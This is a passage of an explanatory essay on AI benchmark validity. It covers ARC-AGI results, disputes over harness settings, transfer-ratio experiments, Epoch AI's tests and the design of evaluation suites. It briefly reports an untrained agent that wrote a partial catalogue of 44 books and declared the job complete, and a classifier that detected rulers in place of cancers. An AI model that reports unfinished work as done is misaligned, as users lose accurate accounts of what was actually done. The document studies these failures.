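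Shortcuts could solve some of the puzzles. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years, rising from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed an ability "never seen before in the GPT-family models" to adapt to new tasks. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles intended for training, but the reported scores came from other puzzles.

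Much smaller systems can also get respectable scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which solved 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters. CompressARC has just 76,000 parameters and no earlier training. It learns each puzzle separately in about 20 minutes and solves 20 percent of them. Because CompressARC needs so little information to learn, it ought to count as intelligent on Chollet's definition, but it can only do grid puzzles. Chollet's formula accounts for this by averaging over every task in the scope, and CompressARC would score zero on almost all of them. A score on the puzzles alone leaves out those other tasks.

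#### Signs of contamination

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, in the same format but with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. Its makers, Chollet and colleagues, test models with prompts that write each grid as rows of numbers and mention neither colours nor ARC. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. The researchers conclude that ARC material is well represented in the model, but they can't tell whether this happened by accident or how much it raised the score.

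Gemini could know the colour code without having seen the private puzzles. The greater risk is practice on puzzles that resemble them. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could generate this practice material. A model invents puzzles, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After enough rounds, the developer has millions of practice puzzles, and any private puzzle is likely to be close to one of them. Contestants have openly used invented puzzles. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest with 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, used them heavily.

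Keeping the test puzzles secret was not enough, because they were too similar to the public ones. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and researchers could learn little more about the best models from either benchmark.

### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The benchmark consists of 135 turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players can use up to five keys, undo a move, and in some games click on a cell. Nobody tells them what the keys do or how to win.

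ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains the workings of a game called cd82. A successful player would go through roughly these steps:

1. Press the keys and see what happens. One rotates a container, and another pours paint from it.
2. Notice that the container's position determines which side of the picture gets the paint.
3. Guess that the pattern in the top-left corner is the picture to copy.
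4. Work out which rotations and pours will produce that pattern, in what order, and carry them out.
5. Use the same knowledge in the next level, which is harder.

Eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished all six levels. By its fourth move, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had found the key that rotates the container, and by its sixth, the key that pours paint, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored zero. In another game, it completed the first level in 37 moves despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. It never recovered on the second level, which required the real rule. Prior learning can hurt performance as well as help it. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, such as Tetris and Frogger, and wasted moves as a result.

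The designers tried to make prepared skills useless. They avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They also checked whether one program could solve two of their games while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs placed end to end. If it could, the games were probably too similar. A bundle of narrow programs would therefore need something close to a new program for every game. The games fall into three sets:

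- The 25 public games show everyone the format.
- The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models. These games have to pass through the developers' servers, so they could leak, although the developers must agree not to keep them.
- It reserves the other 55, the fully private games, for its contest, where entries run without sending the games to outside companies.

The private games deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones, to correct the weakness of ARC-AGI-1 and 2.

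### Counting moves

The score depends on how many moves a player needs as well as on whether it succeeds. For each level, the original rule was

score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25 percent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 percent. Only actions that affect the game count, so there is no penalty for longer reasoning between moves. Later levels have more weight because people and machines sometimes pass the first one by luck. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

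Chollet suggested something similar in 2019, writing that counting how much feedback a test-taker needs would measure intelligence, as he defined it, more directly than scoring answers as right or wrong. The number of moves is a rough measure of E, the experience in the formula. It reflects P much less well, because it doesn't count what the model learned before the game began.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the human baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. The foundation later changed it to the median player among those who completed the level, because it had found that one lucky choice by a good player could set a standard that others had no fair chance of reaching. It also raised the maximum score for a level to 115 percent, so that one weak level would not pull down an otherwise excellent result, but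 kept the maximum for a whole game at 100 percent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that together these changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

The foundation often says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, usually out of about ten who tried. In its data on the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on those games. A model that scores 100 percent is therefore doing much better than a typical person.

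### The scores and the harness dispute

The scores rose quickly in 2026, but not all of them were measured on the same games or with the same software harness around the model.

| Month (2026) | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Four leading models | Semi-private | Standard | Below 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
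| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | OpenAI's | 100% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Semi-private | Not stated | 99.1% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Not stated | 97.7% |

The squared penalty can't explain the low March scores. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model that completed every level right at that limit would score (1/5)², or 4 percent. The best model in the revised launch results, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, so it must have failed nearly all the levels outright.

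In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute the low scores of the company's models partly to the standard harness, which deleted a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of deleting them, a process called compaction. The score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

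The foundation had chosen a minimal harness to compare all models under the same conditions and to prevent anyone from writing advice about the games into the software. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that harnesses made for the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general settings available to all of a company's customers were acceptable. He conceded that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, and asked for clear reports of settings and costs. The foundation now publishes results both with the minimal harness and with these general settings, and calls the second harness the "Provider Adapter".

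Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to a comparison that spread widely in September, between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6's 7.8 percent. Astra's score used OpenAI's harness, while GPT-5.6's used the standard one. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. Constantin adds that Astra scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning setting turned off, well above its best result in the standard harness.

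But Constantin's title goes too far. With the same kind of memory, GPT-5.6 scored only 38.3 percent on the public games, so the harness can't produce a near-perfect score by itself. It also contains no information about the games. OpenAI's harness is the fairer choice for comparing models with people, because a person playing cd82 remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness is better for comparing models that have to rely on their own notes.

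In the standard harness, Astra scored higher with its reasoning setting off (35.2 percent) than with it on low (17.5 percent), which suggests that those notes matter a lot. With private reasoning off, it may have done more of its thinking in the visible replies, which that harness keeps. But the foundation runs each test only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

Comparisons between the public and semi-private games are also uncertain. The technical report describes the private games as much harder, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 did better on the public games with the same harness, which fits the report's description, but one model's results aren't enough to show which description is right.

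### Evidence of transfer

Astra's result is much better evidence of transfer than a high score on a familiar exam. The semi-private games were not public, their mechanics differed from those of the public games, and the score rewarded quick learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's harness and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the median among people who completed the level, and an average of 51.7 percent fewer actions per level.

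Before the launch, the foundation thought that models might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people. It now says that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. Astra's notes are consistent with real understanding of the rules. It recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next, in a shorthand it made up for each game.

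In the earlier formula for a suite of tasks, q is the probability that training covered a given task. For the exact semi-private games, q should be close to zero unless they leaked. A system that had only stored answers, or a separate program for each game it had trained on, would then have almost no chance of finishing 55 of the games, so either one explains the score very poorly.

OpenAI could still have prepared Astra more broadly, by training it on thousands of invented games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. Three public games had been available since July 2025 and all 25 since March 2026, so any developer had time to study the format before Astra's release in September. ARC Prize's account of the result does not say whether OpenAI did this, and OpenAI's article about GPT-5.6 does not discuss training on such games. ARC Prize tries to exclude models built for the benchmark by testing general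 products from companies with substantial revenue. A tested model is therefore unlikely to have been trained only for ARC-AGI-3, but a company can easily add similar games to a general model's training.

The foundation's own contest provides the best evidence of what preparation can achieve, since entrants can build systems specially for the games. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs, an AI research group, won it with 72.56 percent. That is higher than Astra's score in the standard harness, though on a different set of hidden games. ARC Prize (2026) describes the entry that won Tufa Labs an interim prize in June, a small language model that treats each game as a programming problem and writes and runs Python to solve it. So people who know the format in advance can build a system that copes with many games they have never seen.

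If OpenAI did use similar games, Astra might still have learned more widely useful skills, such as exploring, forming a theory and dropping it when it fails. That would be transfer, but it might extend only to small games on a grid. A hospital that wanted to know whether Astra could learn an unfamiliar booking system would have to test that separately.

Even if OpenAI used no such games, the result wouldn't establish that Astra learns as efficiently as people by Chollet's full definition. Astra needed little experience inside each game, but it had learned from a vast amount of text before the first move. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test built on core knowledge should not be used for systems with more extensive priors. His formula counts only relevant priors, so Astra's knowledge of French history doesn't count, but its knowledge of programming and video games may well matter. The human players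 also had years of practice with screens and, in many cases, probably with games. Nobody has measured the relevant knowledge of Astra or the human players, so comparing their actions is only part of what the definition requires.

Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's main formula doesn't include cost, although he noted that examiners might also want to measure efficiency in computation, time or energy.

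### Evidence of narrowness

A different result with Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a score on these games can come from the people who design the harness. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested them on all the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0 on BP35. The Decoder describes TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one. The foundation concludes that hand-built strategies don't carry over to unseen games.

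That conclusion may well be right, but this example is not clear evidence for it. Neither game is among the three that *ARC-AGI-3* names as the harnesses' targets. BP35 was also much harder for people. Only 2 of 14 finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. Still, the same model with the same software scored 97.1 percent on one game and failed at the other, so anyone who saw only the first score would have badly misjudged how it would do on the second.

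The older ARC benchmarks provide a clearer warning. Several models do well on the puzzles and very badly on the games:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't specify the harness used for these scores, and a harness that discards reasoning might account for part of the gap. But even if a better harness tripled both models' scores on ARC-AGI-3, as one did for GPT-5.6 on the public games, they would remain below 20 percent. All three benchmarks assume the same core knowledge and were designed to test learning. If high scores on the puzzles reflected a general ability to learn, we would expect the models to do better on the games.

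These models may have practised on so many similar puzzles that they no longer needed to learn much during the test. Or they may be good at finding a rule in examples that someone else has chosen, but bad at choosing their own experiments. In either case, the puzzle scores measured less than the benchmark's name suggests. Models such as Astra do well on all three versions, so this objection doesn't apply to them, though they could still fail in the same way on a fourth.

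ARC Prize says that Astra represents "meaningful progress towards generalization", but also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The foundation took the same position at the launch, when it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Chollet held that any true AGI would be able to solve the games, since ordinary people can, but this doesn't mean that anything that solves them is an AGI. His standard, from December 2024, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

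The foundation also advises caution because its games have fixed rules, definite goals and no random events. Chess shares these features, and van Gelder thought special methods might succeed in closed systems of this kind without common sense. Unlike Deep Blue, Astra had to discover the rules for itself, but every game had a complete set of rules to discover.

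## Transfer experiments and the design of suites that test for it

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6 Astra practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, so its score can't show how much training on other kinds of tasks helped. Researchers who control a model's training can measure this directly. They test the model on two groups of tasks, train it on one group, and test it on both again. If nothing else has changed, any improvement on the group it wasn't trained on is transfer.

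### The transfer ratio

Researchers call the trained group "held-in" and the other group "held-out". Dividing one gain by the other gives a transfer ratio:

T = average gain on held-out tasks / average gain on held-in tasks

If a model gains 30 points on held-in tasks and 6 on held-out tasks, T is 6/30, or 0.2. A ratio of 0 means training helped only with the kinds of task it covered, and a ratio of 1 means it helped as much on held-out tasks as on held-in ones. A negative ratio means training on some tasks made the model worse at others.

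The rival explanations of correlated benchmark scores imply different values of the ratio, T. If a developer trains a model on only one of five skills, T is 0 when the skills share only a budget and about 1 when a single general ability underlies all five. In the mutualism model with M = 0.15, T is 0.27. In Thomson's account, T is 0.5 if each test uses a random half of the bonds and training strengthens all the bonds that one test uses. Real results won't match any of these figures exactly, but a ratio near 0 would be hard to reconcile with a single general ability.

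Researchers should publish both gains along with the ratio, because a small held-in gain makes the ratio unstable. If training adds only 2 points to the held-in score and the held-out score also rises by 2 by chance, T is 1. The ratio also assumes that a point is worth the same on both groups of tasks, an assumption Lewis attacks, and its value depends on how different the two groups are.

### Training in one environment at a time

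*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a transfer experiment in five text environments. In WebShop the model buys products from an online shop, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it makes Minecraft items, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a small grid. The researchers used copies of two small open-weight models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They trained each copy in one environment with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and then tested it in all five.

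The larger model's gains, in percentage points, were:

| Trained in | Gain there | Average gain in the other four | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.9 | 4.8 | 0.08 |
| SearchQA | 14.9 | 5.9 | 0.40 |
| TextCraft | 47.3 | 6.7 | 0.14 |
| ALFWorld | 65.4 | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 | −0.15 |

On average, the larger model gained 41 points where it had trained and 3.4 elsewhere, a ratio of 0.08. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3, a ratio of 0.07. SearchQA's ratio was high, at 0.40, mostly because training there produced only a small gain in SearchQA itself. Training in TextCraft raised scores elsewhere slightly more than training in SearchQA did.

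The results vary widely around the averages. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of a model, a training environment and a different test environment, and fell in the other 12. Training the larger model in SearchQA raised its WebShop score by 18 points. Before training, it tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. Afterwards it searched for the key details and was better at picking them out of the results. Training in BabyAI instead cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list, which the other environments don't provide.

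The same study shows why the choice of held-out tasks matters so much. The researchers divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones. Training the larger model on easy WebShop tasks raised its score by 44 points on easy tasks and by 60 on hard ones. Treating the hard tasks as the held-out group gives a ratio of 1.4, while using other environments gives 0.08. The model had learned how the shop works, which helped with every task there but with very few in other environments.

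Xi and colleagues also trained models in five environments, one after another. Scores in the earlier environments usually held up well, and the final models did about as well as models trained on a mixture of all five. This is a good way to build a useful product, but high scores in the five environments then reflect training in each of them.

These were small models from 2024, and stronger ones may transfer more. But *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gains from training in one domain carried over inconsistently to others and could vanish on problems that required a different pattern of reasoning.

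### Training on many kinds of office work

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, found considerably more transfer. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the result. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks in 27 categories of professional work, including spreadsheets, calendars, file systems and web browsing. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. None of the tasks involved software engineering.

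At first the model almost never completed a task, so reinforcement learning had few successes to reward. The researchers therefore started by training it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. They then used reinforcement learning on the same 363 tasks, giving partial credit for each requirement met. They tested the resulting model on 40 new tasks from the same collection and on five outside benchmarks.

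| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 new tasks from the same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

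The average gain on the outside benchmarks was 5.4 points, so T is 5.4/17.5, or 0.31. This figure is rough because the 17.5 points represent a rise from 4 completed tasks to 11. The ratio would have been 0.43 with a rise to 9 tasks and 0.24 with a rise to 13.

Toolathlon is also less of an outside benchmark than the others, because the training tasks drew inspiration from it and reuse some of its tools. Without it, the average gain is 4.4 points and the ratio is 0.25.

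The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the best evidence of transfer in the study. With 731 tasks, the margin of error from the choice of tasks is about 4 points, so that choice is unlikely to explain a gain of 5.8 points. The trained model also worked differently. It ran a formal test of its code in 73 percent of attempts, up from 38 percent, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Similar habits appeared in office tasks. When asked to compile a library catalogue, the original model wrote a file of 44 books, read it back and declared the job complete. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors.

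During training, the model got a little credit for using tools and finishing normally even when it did the task badly, so some of the improvement may come from learning to do those two things more reliably. That would still help on other benchmarks, but it is a less interesting kind of transfer. Kimi K2.6 may also have acquired careful habits from programming, which the model then picked up by imitating it on the office tasks. The researchers could test this by skipping the imitation stage, but they would need a model good enough to start without it. They also completed only one full training run, so it is unknown how much the result would vary between runs.

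Variety may explain why this ratio is higher than those of Xi and colleagues, but the two studies also differ in model size, training method and the distance between trained and untrained tasks. Mehta and colleagues offer some support for variety, since further passes through the same 363 tasks brought no improvement and eventually made the model worse. A fair test would train copies of one model on 1, 5 and 25 environments, with the same total amount of training, and compare them on the same held-out group.

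### Training a model to learn

Researchers can also train models to work out new rules. Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, built seven text environments in which a series of tasks shares a hidden pattern. In one, the model plays ten rounds of guessing a number between 1 and 1,000. The answer is always 137 or 793, but nobody tells the model this. It might take nine guesses in the first round, halving the range each time, but by the tenth it needs only one or two if it has noticed the pattern.

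Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes failed to notice such patterns, or noticed them but didn't use them reliably. Reinforcement learning on whole series of tasks made models better at this, including in environments kept out of training. Mittal and colleagues conclude that the trained models had partly learned a general strategy for adapting. But all seven environments are short text games built on the same software, so it is unclear how well the strategy would transfer to other kinds of tasks.

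### Models whose training is secret

Outsiders can't run these experiments on the leading commercial models. Epoch AI instead looks for tasks that companies probably haven't trained on.

The secret game mentioned earlier is a variant of a well-known one. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) contains 100 positions from it, and a model has to find the best move in each. A program created the positions by playing random games and keeping positions with only one best move. Secrecy stops companies from preparing specifically for this benchmark. But a company could have trained its models on the game anyway, since it is well known. The models' improvement therefore counts as transfer only if Epoch is right that such training is unlikely.

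Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, tests much larger tasks. A model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original and read the documentation and some example tests. About a third of the tests stay hidden, so a table of stored answers in the style of Block's machine would fail. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same work.

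For its leaderboard, Epoch AI has models rebuild existing programs, each in a common language, usually Go, and in a much rarer one, usually Ada. The models score similarly in both, which suggests that most of their programming skill isn't tied to one language. The similar scores don't show that the models could design a program from scratch, because most of the original programs are public, and a model that remembered the code in Go could translate it into Ada. However, Epoch found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they had apparently memorised.

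#### Learning a long board game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench has models repeatedly play the opening section of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The section takes an experienced person two to four hours, and players can complete up to 21 objectives. The models can take notes between games, and only the last few games count toward the score.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same after 30 games as at the start, far below an expert's 20 objectives. The models explored few of the possible decks and kept making the same tactical mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.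 Epoch concluded that models were still fairly limited by their training distributions.

That conclusion needed revising within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure of learning, which compares a model's best result at the end of ten games with its best result when it has only two games and must score immediately. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra games in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. Models that had probably never trained on this game could now learn it from their own notes. This is decent indirect evidence of transfer, although companies may have trained the models to take notes in other long tasks.

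Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch then banned the card, although it accepted that the strategy was legitimate and the best human player had used it too. The ban makes the game a better test of varied skills, but the human scores were recorded before the ban, so comparing them with newer models' scores may be unfair to the models.

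### Design choices for a suite

A suite can be designed to reduce the risk of mistaking preparation for transfer. Each precaution has a drawback, and some make others harder to implement.

#### What goes into the test

The held-out group should consist of whole environments. If a suite only sets aside some questions from each environment, knowledge of that environment will look like transfer, as in the WebShop example. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2026) found the same weakness in existing reinforcement learning benchmarks, where training on the practice questions worked nearly as well as training on the test questions. But environments take much longer to build than questions. A suite with 20 tasks in each of 40 environments also has only 40 independent examples of new software, no matter how precisely it measures performance in each.

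Secret tasks protect against copying and targeted practice. Using each set of tasks only once prevents developers from learning about it from repeated scores. But secrecy requires outsiders to trust the examiner. Epoch doesn't publish the prompt, positions or transcripts for its mystery game, so nobody else can check whether the instructions were clear. Single use also makes it hard to compare a model tested in January with one tested in June, unless the examiner can run the older model on the new tasks.

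Procedural generation uses a program to create an almost unlimited supply of tasks as needed. OpenAI's Procgen, from 2019, generates new levels for 16 video games. A system that has memorised particular levels fails on the new ones, but the new levels still test only those 16 games. DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, also varies the goals and the landscape. A developer who has a copy of the generator can practise on millions of its tasks, which weakens the test. Programs also tend to produce some impossible or trivial tasks, which someone has to filter out.

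People can invent games that no generator would produce, as the designers of ARC-AGI-3 did. This guards against a model having read about the rules or practised the same game under another name. But inventing games is slow and expensive, and designers borrow from games they know, so an invented game may be less new than they think. The game also has to be worth learning. If nobody could have prepared for it because its rules are arbitrary, it might have little in common with any real work.

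#### How to run the comparison

Equal practice before the test keeps examiners from mistaking familiarity with the format for ability. Examiners who can't train a commercial model can instead give every model the same practice tasks in its prompt, which is easier but less effective. Too much practice would turn the held-out tasks into training tasks, so practice should cover only the format and controls.

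A learning curve shows how much a model improved during a test, which a final score does not. Two models might both reach 80 percent on their tenth attempt, even if one started at 80 and the other at 20. Only the second would have learned during the test, since the first already knew what to do. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* reports average reward and average gain from experience separately. GPT-5.4 ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code on reward (0.189 to 0.185) but below it on gain (0.189 to 0.241).

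Curves cost more because every task needs many attempts, and they invite overconfident forecasts. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) followed models for 12 hours on 134 tasks and fitted this curve to their average scores:

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid / t)^β]

S_max is the score the model would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls the curve's shape. The fit was extremely close for all five models. It puts S_max at 63 percent for GLM 5.1 and 55 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, although after 12 hours GLM 5.1 is at 38 percent and Opus 4.8 at 51. If both curves held, GLM 5.1 would take the lead after about two weeks, roughly 30 times longer than the experiment lasted. S_max is therefore a poor basis for deciding which model learns better.

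Human baselines help examiners tell a hard task from a broken one. They should come from people's first attempts, since long-time users' results don't show how hard a program is to learn. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes a similar standard for games, in which an AI system should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. Small groups give noisy results. When five chess players each tried about 20 of Epoch AI's chess puzzles, players rated 2,400 and 2,035 both got 75 percent, and one rated 2,265 got 50 percent. Larger groups are expensive. For EBR-bench, Epoch recruited 15 people for up to 60 hours each at $30 an hour, which could have cost $27,000 before bonuses.

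Examiners should also fix the harness in advance and publish it. ARC-AGI-3 showed how much memory settings can affect scores, and EBR-bench shows that any single setting favours some models over others. When Epoch made models summarise their history sooner, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Testing each model with both a common harness and the one its maker recommends is fairer than using only one, but it doubles the number of runs.

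### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer wants to know whether training a model on some office software helps it use software it has never seen. A fairly small suite could answer this:

1. Designers who don't work on the model build 40 small office systems, such as a booking desk, a stockroom and a billing department. Each has its own screens, vocabulary and rules, with 20 test tasks and a program that generates practice tasks.
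2. Before any model sees the systems, five people try each one for the first time. The designers replace any system in which fewer than three of the five complete half the tasks. At two hours per person and $30 an hour, the first round costs $12,000.
3. The designers assign 15 systems to training and 25 to the held-out group at random, keeping any that share screens or rules together.
4. The developer gives two copies of the model the same short practice with the controls, using a system outside the suite. One copy then trains on the 15 systems. The developer repeats this step twice with different random settings, in case one training run is unusually lucky.
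5. All the copies attempt the 800 test tasks, without memory from one task to the next, in a harness that the designers have already published. Each gain is the average score of the trained copies minus that of the untrained copies.
6. The copies then attempt ten new tasks in a row in each held-out system, keeping notes. These learning curves show whether training made them faster learners, but they don't affect the main decision.

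The number of held-out systems depends on how much gains vary. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the larger model's 20 gains and losses outside its training environment had a standard deviation of about 8 points. With only 20 tasks per system, 12 points is a safer assumption. The 95 percent margin for the average gain is then

2.06 × 12 / √25 ≈ 5 points

where 2.06 is the usual multiplier for a sample of 25. Before testing begins, the developer and designers publish this rule:

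- If the held-in gain is below 10 points, the training didn't work well enough to test transfer, and there is no verdict.
- If the whole margin around the held-out gain is above zero and T is at least 0.2, the training transferred.
- If the whole margin is below one-fifth of the held-in gain, there was too little transfer to matter.
- Any other result is inconclusive.

With a held-in gain of 30 points, a held-out gain of 8 would count as transfer, because the margin runs from 3 to 13 and T is 0.27, above the threshold of 0.2. A gain of 0.5 would be too little, and a gain of 4 would be inconclusive. The threshold is a judgement about how much transfer is useful, so a developer with different needs could choose another, as long as it did so before seeing the results.

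A test of this size would detect a true held-out gain of 10 points about 95 percent of the time, but a gain of 6 points only about half the time. The developer should also publish the result for every system, because an acceptable average could hide a collapse in performance like the one in WebShop after training in BabyAI.

A hospital choosing a finished commercial model can't train two copies of it, but it could run the model once on the 25 held-out systems and compare the results with people's first attempts. The hospital would learn how well the model handles unfamiliar office software of this kind, but not whether that ability came from transfer or from training on hundreds of similar systems.

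## Whether broad scores predict performance outside the suite

If broad benchmark scores measure a general ability, they should predict success on tasks outside the suite. Anyone can test this by giving the models such tasks. A hospital choosing between two finished models, for example, can't find out how much of their skill came from transfer, but it can check whether the one with better scores also does the hospital's work better.

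A successful prediction would not prove that the models have a general ability. In the earlier example of five unrelated skills that shared a budget, a model's mathematics score predicted its law score only because the developer had paid for both. Repeated failed predictions would be more informative, because they would count against the conclusion of the argument from many tasks, which is that a model will also succeed on untried tasks.

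### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalised in 1955, is how well a test measures the construct it is said to measure. Under American standards for educational tests, Jiang and colleagues write, a developer who reports a single total score should give evidence that the questions behave like measures of a single ability. Another kind of evidence for construct validity is predictive validity, or how well scores predict something outside the test. For example, admissions test scores may predict university grades.

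One thing can predict another without measuring it. Shoe size predicts how well primary-school children read, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Among children in the same class, shoe size predicts almost nothing about how well they read.

In 2024, *Nature* reported that AI beat humans at basic tasks, relying on benchmarks with names such as "Reading Comprehension". The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as beating them at that ability. She calls such names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what a dataset's makers hope it tests.

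One of Mitchell's examples is a program that identified skin cancers from photographs partly by looking for a ruler, which was less common in pictures of harmless growths. Such a program could score well on a test and then fail in a clinic that uses a ruler in every photograph, or in none. Mitchell adds that a test may predict real-world performance in people but not in machines. Someone who can answer questions about a story can usually retell it to a friend, but a program that answers the same questions may not be able to.

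### Rating what each question demands

To decide whether a particular benchmark deserves its name, someone has to examine its questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, did this for 20 benchmarks with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It has five steps:

1. Researchers write 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person.
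2. A language model, GPT-4o, rates every question on every scale. Suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while she is away. A question about where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.
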